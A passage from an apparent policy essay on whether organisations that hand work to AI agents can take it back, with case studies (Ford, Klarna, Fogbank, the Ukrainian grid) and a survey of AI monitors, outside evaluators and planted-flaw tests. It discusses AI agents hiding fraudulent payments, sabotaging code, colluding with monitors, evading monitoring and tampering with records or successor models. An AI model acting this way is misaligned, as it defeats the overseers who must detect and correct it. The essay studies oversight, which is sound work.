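Some of this inspection seems to work well. At one Michigan plant, workers rejected an average of 35 pumps a month in 2023 because of a faulty rubber seal, according to Bend Bulletin's *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality*. The plant installed AI cameras in January 2024, and rejections fell from 26 in December to none in March. Rejections were already falling before the cameras arrived, so the cameras may not explain the whole drop. Poon also told Ghacham (2026), in *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering*, that AI can compare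 hundreds of complicated engine-test readings and pick out slight differences that a person would struggle to see.

So Ford ended up with more experts and more AI. This is sensible for a company whose AI simply makes mistakes, because better data and programming may fix them. If the company suspected that its AI was hiding things, it would first have to establish whether it could rely on the AI's reports at all. The experts would be useful for that mainly if they also inspected some parts themselves.

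By one measure, Ford's quality improved quickly. The research firm J.D. Power surveys owners about problems in their first 90 days with a new car, and Ford rose from 10th among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026. Its score fell by 41, or about 21%, to 152 problems per 100 vehicles. But over the same few years Ford also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas and overhauled its software testing, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the veterans.

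Ford's recall figures are less encouraging. By late June 2026, it had issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Many of these vehicles are older models, so Galhotra expects the numbers to fall as newer ones replace them, but he wouldn't say when. In The Autopian's view, it will take another couple of years to know whether the gray beards fixed the problem.

The 350 specialists equal only 5% of the 7,000 jobs that Ford cut in 2019. The comparison is loose, because many of those jobs had nothing to do with vehicle design. But it suggests that a company may be able to recover its expertise without rehiring everyone, as long as it finds the right people. Ford could recruit from many other companies, because other carmakers and their suppliers also employ engineers who know how car parts fail.

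### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also changed its mind about AI, although it gave very little work back to people. In 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. According to Finextra, its workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it didn't replace people who left.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, which led to "lower quality", and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. When *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported this, Klarna's new scheme for freelance agents had two people in it. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, still wasn't replacing employees who left.

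Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" who worked for Klarna through outside contractors. Klarna hoped the freelancers would eventually replace these agents. An outside engineer who tried the chatbot in 2024 found that it repeated the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. Klarna could therefore send more calls to people without rebuilding anything.

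Klarna went on to delegate more work to AI. By November 2025, it was crediting its chatbot with the work of 853 agents and savings of about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The agent figure is Klarna's own estimate and doesn't measure the quality of the service. But if Klarna had really taken customer service back from the chatbot, the figure should have fallen.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller decision much more completely. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that the bank withdrew the cuts in August and called them an "error".

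In the dispute that led to this reversal, staff noticed something that managers had missed. The bank had said the system reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the workers, replied that calls were going up and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank conceded that the jobs weren't redundant.

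The union had an interest in saving jobs, but its members also knew how busy the phones were. If the bank had cut the jobs a year earlier, fewer people would have been able to contradict its figures. The staff could also use their union and a tribunal to make managers listen, while the officials who objected to Robodebt apparently had no such means. And the bank changed its mind quickly enough to let people keep their jobs.

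### How often companies rehire

A 2026 survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half gives a broader but rougher picture. Just under one in three hiring managers in the United States and Canada who had cut a role primarily because of AI later hired someone for the same or a similar role. The most common reason was that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. They also found they still needed people who could manage relationships and who knew how the organisation worked.

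Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from the message that they cut too many jobs. Its survey also counts managers who rehired, not jobs refilled. If three managers each cut 20 roles and one later refills two, a third of the managers have rehired, but only about 3% of the roles have come back. The result is therefore consistent with companies restoring anything from a large share of the jobs they cut to a very small one.

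It is also unclear why the other two thirds didn't rehire. Some were probably satisfied with the AI. Others may not have found suitable people, or may not have discovered a problem yet. That last group matters most to the argument about replacing staff, but a survey can't identify it because managers can't report a problem that nobody has noticed.

Press reports of rehiring can be misleading as well. In 2023, IBM's chief executive announced a slowdown or pause in hiring for back-office jobs, about 7,800 of which he thought AI could replace over five years. Information Age, however, writes that IBM cut 8,000 workers that year to introduce automation and then rehired some of them. As with Ford, reports turned a more complicated decision into a simple story about a company that fired people and regretted it.

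### Fogbank

All these companies could still find people who knew the work. The United States government had much more trouble when it needed a material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. Its composition is secret. A government plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until the late 1980s, then stopped because no more was needed. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the ageing warheads, so it had to make Fogbank again.

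The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the project in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009). The NNSA, the agency responsible for the warheads, had few records of how Fogbank had been made, and almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. The resulting problems cost an extra $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year.

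Recovering the skill took longer than the delay alone, because the agency had already spent years preparing a new production facility. It had recognised Fogbank as a major risk early on and had a plan to deal with it, but the auditors found that it failed to carry out the plan effectively. Expertise can therefore be slow to replace even when an organisation knows it has lost it.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, explains one of the difficulties. Engineers reconstructed the old process for making Fogbank and followed it carefully, but the new material didn't come out right. They eventually traced the problem to an impurity in one of the ingredients. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the process depended on this impurity, and modern purification removed more of it than the old methods had.

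So even if the government had kept every former worker on call, none of them could have told the engineers what was missing. They might still have helped, because someone who had handled good Fogbank for years could have noticed sooner that the new batches were different. But a trial run while the old plant was still operating would probably have helped more than any number of interviews. Similarly, a company that plans to have AI agents handle its payments could ask a few newcomers to run the department from the written instructions before the clerks leave, and use their mistakes to find what the instructions leave out.

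### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

MacKenzie and Spinardi described this kind of loss more than a decade earlier in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with weapons designers. Much of what the designers knew was explicit, in equations, drawings and computer programs. But they also relied on judgement about which simplifications were safe and which small changes might ruin a weapon. They developed this judgement by designing and testing real weapons alongside experienced colleagues.

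One historical case gives some support to this view. Several British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War and took home a detailed understanding of its design. Britain still needed more than five years to build and test its own, longer than the original American project took. The comparison is imperfect because post-war Britain had much less money and fewer people for the work.

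MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned how, the weapons would in a sense become uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent them in part, rather than just copy what others had done. Even a ban on testing could have part of this effect, because designers would lose their main way of checking their judgement. Clerks who read only AI agents' summaries would also find it harder to check theirs.

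Very little of a payments department's knowledge is as obscure as this. Thousands of companies pay suppliers, and a competent accountant could learn most of the job from people doing it at other companies. Outsiders can't supply the local details, such as which supplier sends everything twice, but a company would relearn these in months, making some mistakes along the way.

### Ukraine's power grid

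The fastest recovery came from an organisation that still had both its staff and its hand-operated equipment. On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, remotely opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to roughly 225,000 customers (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*).

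The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They wiped computers, flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't get through, and destroyed the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations. Even after the distributors regained their computers, they couldn't close many of the breakers remotely, so they sent workers to the substations to close them by hand. Power was back everywhere within about six hours.

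These workers knew the substations, still had breakers that a person could operate on the spot, and didn't have to remember a job they had given up years before. Closing a breaker is also a physical procedure, and pilots kept their manual skills better than their ability to navigate or diagnose a fault.

In *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Wired, 2016), Zetter warns that many American grid control systems have no such manual backup, so a similar attack there could be much harder to reverse. A more modern grid could therefore be worse off. More than two months after the Ukrainian attack, the control centres still weren't fully working, and staff still had to operate breakers by hand. The distributors could cope with this because they had enough people to send.

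### Why recovery took hours or years

The table compares the five cases. The last column gives the time until the work was being done again, which is approximate for Ford and Fogbank.

| Case | Could former staff return? | How long had people stopped doing the work? | Did manual equipment survive? | Could outsiders supply the skill? | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid | They had never left | Not at all | Yes | Not needed | Up to six hours |
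| Commonwealth Bank | Most were still there | Weeks at most | Yes | Probably | About a month |
| Klarna | Contractors were still working | Not at all | Yes | Yes | Could start at once |
| Ford | Many could | Experts had been leaving for years | Yes | Yes, from suppliers and other carmakers | About three years |
| Fogbank | Almost none | More than a decade | No, the agency needed a new facility | No, the process was secret | Several years |

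Five cases can't show how much each of these conditions matters, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. An organisation that gave up a function long ago has probably also lost the staff who did it and scrapped the equipment. But the Ford case shows that outsiders can partly make up for lost staff, and the Fogbank case shows how slow the work can be when nobody outside has the skill.

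Equipment may matter more for office work than it first appears. A payments clerk needs software that lets her open an invoice, compare it with an order and release the money. If a company replaces that software with a system that only AI agents can use, it may have to restore the old software before returning clerks can work. Keeping the old software running would serve the same purpose as keeping circuit breakers that people can close by hand.

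These cases also suggest that the invented model of the payments department, in which the chance of taking the work back halves every 12 months, is too simple. After 15 years that chance would be about 0.003%, yet the United States did learn to make Fogbank again. With enough money and patience, an organisation can probably recover most functions. It is less clear whether it can do so before the lack of them causes serious harm.

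The answer depends on how long the function can wait. Ford spent three years rebuilding its expertise and kept selling cars throughout, though recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The warheads could wait an extra year because the old ones were still in service. A city can't wait that long for electricity in December. The payments department is in between, since suppliers will tolerate a few late payments but may stop deliveries after a week or two. Even the month Commonwealth Bank took would be too long, so the finance director would need people who could start within days, or would have to keep using the suspect agents while the company looked for them.

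### Problems that people could see

Ford's AI tools didn't resist when engineers reprogrammed them, and Klarna's chatbot didn't try to keep its customers. The hackers in the Ukrainian case come closest to an opponent that resists, since they worked to delay the recovery. They failed partly because the breakers used in the recovery could be operated without a computer. A misaligned agent might also delete records that people need or tamper with backups, so a company would be safer if the agent had no access to the clerks' records and tools.

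In each case, people also found out about the problem because something visibly went wrong. Ford had warranty claims and recalls, the bank's phones kept ringing, and the new Fogbank failed its tests. In Ukraine, one operator watched his cursor move by itself and open the breakers. But by then the hackers had been inside the distributors' networks for at least six months, and nobody had stopped them while they were only preparing.

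A sham supplier doesn't complain, so a company whose AI agents are paying one has no reason to call its clerks back while they are still available. If people noticed the fault in the first month, the company could be in Commonwealth Bank's position, with most of its staff still in their jobs, but if it stayed hidden for ten years, the company would be closer to the Fogbank case, in which most of the people who knew how to make the material had left.

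## Substitutes for the missing staff: AI monitors, outside evaluators and reserved decisions

A sham supplier won't complain, but an AI monitor could still notice the payments to it. AI monitors read far more than people can. If they also notice at least as much as employees do, the fifth step of the argument about staff fails.

### Monitors compared with employees

The best public evidence for this reply is OpenAI's March 2026 description of how it monitors its own coding agents. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reads the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, messages and tool use. It judges whether the agent did what the user intended and followed the company's rules. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session it assigns a severity level, and it alerts the safety and security teams if something looks wrong.

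In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people as moderately severe, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and rated none at the highest level. The monitor had already flagged every interaction that employees reported as misbehaviour, and it found others that people would probably have missed.

This counts heavily against the argument about staff, at least for misbehaviour that an employee would spot while using an agent. If nobody at OpenAI had reported anything in those five months, the company would apparently still have learned of the same cases.

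But the comparison leaves out cases that both the monitor and the employees missed. Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, in 100 obvious cases and 100 subtle ones.

| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that happened | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reported by employees | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Caught by neither | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The company would see that its monitor had caught all 30 cases that employees reported and 90 others. Statisticians often estimate a hidden total from two overlapping counts by multiplying the counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 120 × 30 / 30 = 120, which would mean the monitor had missed nothing. The estimate is wrong because employees report the cases that are easy to see, while the method assumes they report a random sample.

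OpenAI accepts that the match doesn't rule out subtler misbehaviour, and Shapiro reports that the company can't yet say with confidence how much its monitor misses in real use. In one test, an agent secretly tried to sabotage changes to OpenAI's code. The monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy in many ways.

But the staff also missed the 80 cases that the monitor missed, so those cases aren't a reason to keep staff. Employees add something only if they can notice what the monitor can't. They may know things that never appear in an agent's session, such as what the payments clerk learns at lunch with her friend from the warehouse. They may also be working where no monitor is running. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages during tests that the company's monitors didn't cover.

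### Monitors that learn from people's reactions

AI can also find misbehaviour that its users don't recognise. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset or discouraged, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems the judges found.

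GPT-5 was a better judge than two older, less capable OpenAI models. On a test set that human experts had labelled, it found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms. Sheahan concludes that the ability to find misalignment should grow as models improve. Monitors may therefore not always have today's weaknesses.

However, this method starts from a human reaction. One user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted whole rows. The user complained that all the data was gone, and Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without that complaint. In a payments department where agents deal with other agents, no person is there to react. A company that replaced its clerks would lose both the clerks' own reports and the reactions that help this kind of monitor find faults.

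### Shared blind spots

A monitor may also share the blind spots of the agents it watches, and Pistillo and colleagues add that it might even collude with them. If more capable monitors catch more misbehaviour, the obvious choice is the company's best model, but that may well be the model doing the work. A model from another developer would probably fail in somewhat different ways, though it might be weaker. Using both would help, as long as somebody investigates the cases where they disagree.

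The invented model of the payments department included a monitor that could not detect 30% of cases, but nobody knows the percentage for any real monitor. Measuring it would take tests on misbehaviour that the monitor's makers didn't have in mind when they built it.

### Agents that report what they come across

Unlike an AI monitor, whose job is to look for misbehaviour, the clerks noticed problems while doing other work, and some researchers want AI agents to do the same. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI companies, proposes giving agents a channel for reporting misconduct and training them to use it. In its main example, an agent is speeding up a training process when it happens to open a permissions file and finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. The agent traces the permission change to the employee it is working for, so it reports the evidence without telling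 that employee.

Part of the essay's case is that, as AI takes over the research, employees may no longer understand the details well enough to recognise misconduct, and those who do speak up can suffer serious consequences. Agents will have direct access to the evidence, but if they tell the person they work for, that person may be the culprit or may accidentally warn whoever is.

Deciding whether to report something also takes judgement. In another of the essay's examples, an agent finds that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test because they were "flaky", meaning that they gave inconsistent results. The removal could be an attempt to hide a failure. The agent checks the history, sees that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report.

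Agents that lack this judgement could produce many false alarms. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents made one mistaken report every 1,000 days, the company would receive 30 a day, or 210 a week. That is more than four times the number of transcripts that people there read in its dedicated safety review. Correct reports could easily get lost among the mistaken ones.

Secrecy is another difficulty. An agent that investigates its own user may need to keep private notes and hide its reasoning from that user, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that a misaligned agent could use both for scheming. The essay therefore says monitors should be able to read everything the user can't. It also predicts that companies will resist such agents, since an agent that reports its own employer may be bad for business. Some models already do something like this. Anthropic describes such behaviour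 in Claude Opus 4.7 as unintended, and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see evidence of serious wrongdoing.

According to the essay, reporting by AI will be most useful, for now, against misconduct by people, because people can inspect and correct a misaligned AI directly without anyone having to report it. This seems too optimistic, because somebody first has to know which AI to inspect. If the agents that objected before the Hugging Face breach had been able to report to someone with the power to end the test, the matter might have come to light days earlier.

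### Naming an agent to be responsible

A company could also have its agents check one another, as the payments department did when it added more agents to check the first ones. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this keeps a team of agents as safe as a single agent on the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

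(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal to some extent.

AI teams of one manager and eight programmers sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. But capability didn't predict the size of the gap in general. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

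On the sepsis task, teams scored an average of 24 points below single agents across the models. Much of the gap arose because each agent in a team was responsible for only its own part of the software. Teams were therefore less likely to test the whole thing, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. After accounting for those three behaviours, Srinivasan and colleagues found a difference of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

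Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to focus on safety, and neither did a group chat. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anybody's part, worked better. On the sepsis task this raised the average by 26 points, although the results were uneven for two of the models. The most reliable approach combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, for a gain of 32 points.

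None of the agents had a hidden goal, so the experiment is about neglect. All of them were Claude models, and a safety lead that shared the payment agents' flaw would presumably approve their false delivery checks. Still, the experiment is evidence that adding checkers doesn't automatically make a system safer.

### Outside evaluators

People from outside the company could do some of the checking instead. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

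Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The assessment that METR published three weeks later had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Anthropic said it made its many redactions to that assessment to avoid helping other AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped from the assessment partway through.

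Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though those examiners have legal authority and METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Those ties are a reason for caution, but a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave very few qualified evaluators, because people who know how these companies work tend to have met the people who work there.

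OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "embedded assessors". Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce will see a few models, including their raw reasoning, and will take no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions.

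Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap for the public, because the model that broke into the Medicare portal was a research model. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. This gives the evaluators a way around managers who don't want to listen, which could have helped the officials who objected to Robodebt.

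Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

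OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

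Outside evaluators aren't a direct substitute for clerks, because six people among 30,000 agents have 5,000 agents each and can't expect to notice much by chance. They are better placed to check whether the company's monitors work and cover everything, and what managers do with the alerts. Evaluators also learn a lot from employees, and a company that had replaced most of its staff would have fewer people who could tell them where to look.

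### Planted flaws

An organisation could settle much of this disagreement by measuring what its checks miss. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds to see how often they spot them. American medical laboratories also have to process test samples without being told the correct results, which the regulator knows.

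Apollo Research has planted flaws to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November 2026 nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' flags. OpenAI lists reliability standards for these reviewers as future work. Apollo would gain work if governments required such tests, but the gap it points to is real. Without such tests, nobody on either side of the argument can say how much protection a company loses when it cuts its reviewers.

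The test would be most informative if it measured reviewers separately from employees who see the work directly. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws and its monitor flags 80 of them. Reviewers dismiss 8 of those flags as false alarms, so 28 flaws get through. Better reviewers could catch those 8, but not the other 20, because they see only what the monitor sends them. An employee who works with the code might find some of the 20. If employees found 15, the company would have a strong reason to keep them, and if they found none, it would learn that monitors had already replaced this part of their job.

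Such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also include only the kinds of flaws their designers thought to plant. Even so, test results are much better evidence than a count of the cases people happened to report.

Apollo's second measure is the time from an agent's action to the remedy. Anthropic has said that people almost always review flagged transcripts within a week, but not how long they then take to fix the problem. A week might be fine for a paper on research misconduct, but several more payments could go to a sham supplier in that time.

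### Decisions that only people can make

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to publish a list of decisions they will never hand to AI. Candidates include starting a very expensive training run, releasing a model, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. A payments department could let only staff approve new suppliers or change the limit above which a person must see an invoice.

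Reserving a decision doesn't ensure that a person really makes it, as the trial of data analysts working with Claude Code showed. Apollo therefore suggests a further test in which agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and the company counts how many the responsible people overrule. It also wants companies to disclose any case where an AI made a reserved decision anyway.

Unlike the other substitutes, a list of reserved decisions requires the company to keep competent people. A finance director who approves 20 new suppliers a month, and calls a few of them, gets some practice at judging suppliers but none at running the department. The list therefore helps more with preventing harm than with taking the work back from the AI.

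### A second AI in place of the clerks

If the company does have to switch off its payment agents, it might give the work to another AI system instead of to people. This is the best reply to the part of the argument about lost expertise, since a second system could be ready in hours and doesn't get rusty. In the invented model, a department with two people and no monitor had a 40% chance of correction. If there is also a 50% chance that a trustworthy replacement is available, whatever happens to the staff's know-how, the result is

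0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70

With a 90% chance it would be 94%, as high as with 100 clerks. The replacement would not speed up noticing, which would still take the two people about two years on average.

The company would first have to know several things about the second system, most importantly whether it has the same fault. Testing for this is hard because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in actual use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Choosing a system from a different developer gives only some reassurance that it doesn't share the fault.

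It also matters whether the suspect system has influenced its replacement. A payments department would need to check that the old agents haven't altered the supplier list or left instructions in files that the new ones will read. AI companies have a harder problem, because their agents help to train and test the next model. A misaligned agent could pass its goals on to that model, or spoil the tests that would have revealed them, so replacing the agent might not remove the problem.

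Finally, the company needs a way to judge the new system's work that doesn't rely on either AI. The finance director could run the new system on last year's invoices and compare its decisions with the warehouse's records, which neither system can edit. That would show whether the new system catches the missing deliveries that the old one hid, but she would still need someone who knows what the goods should cost.
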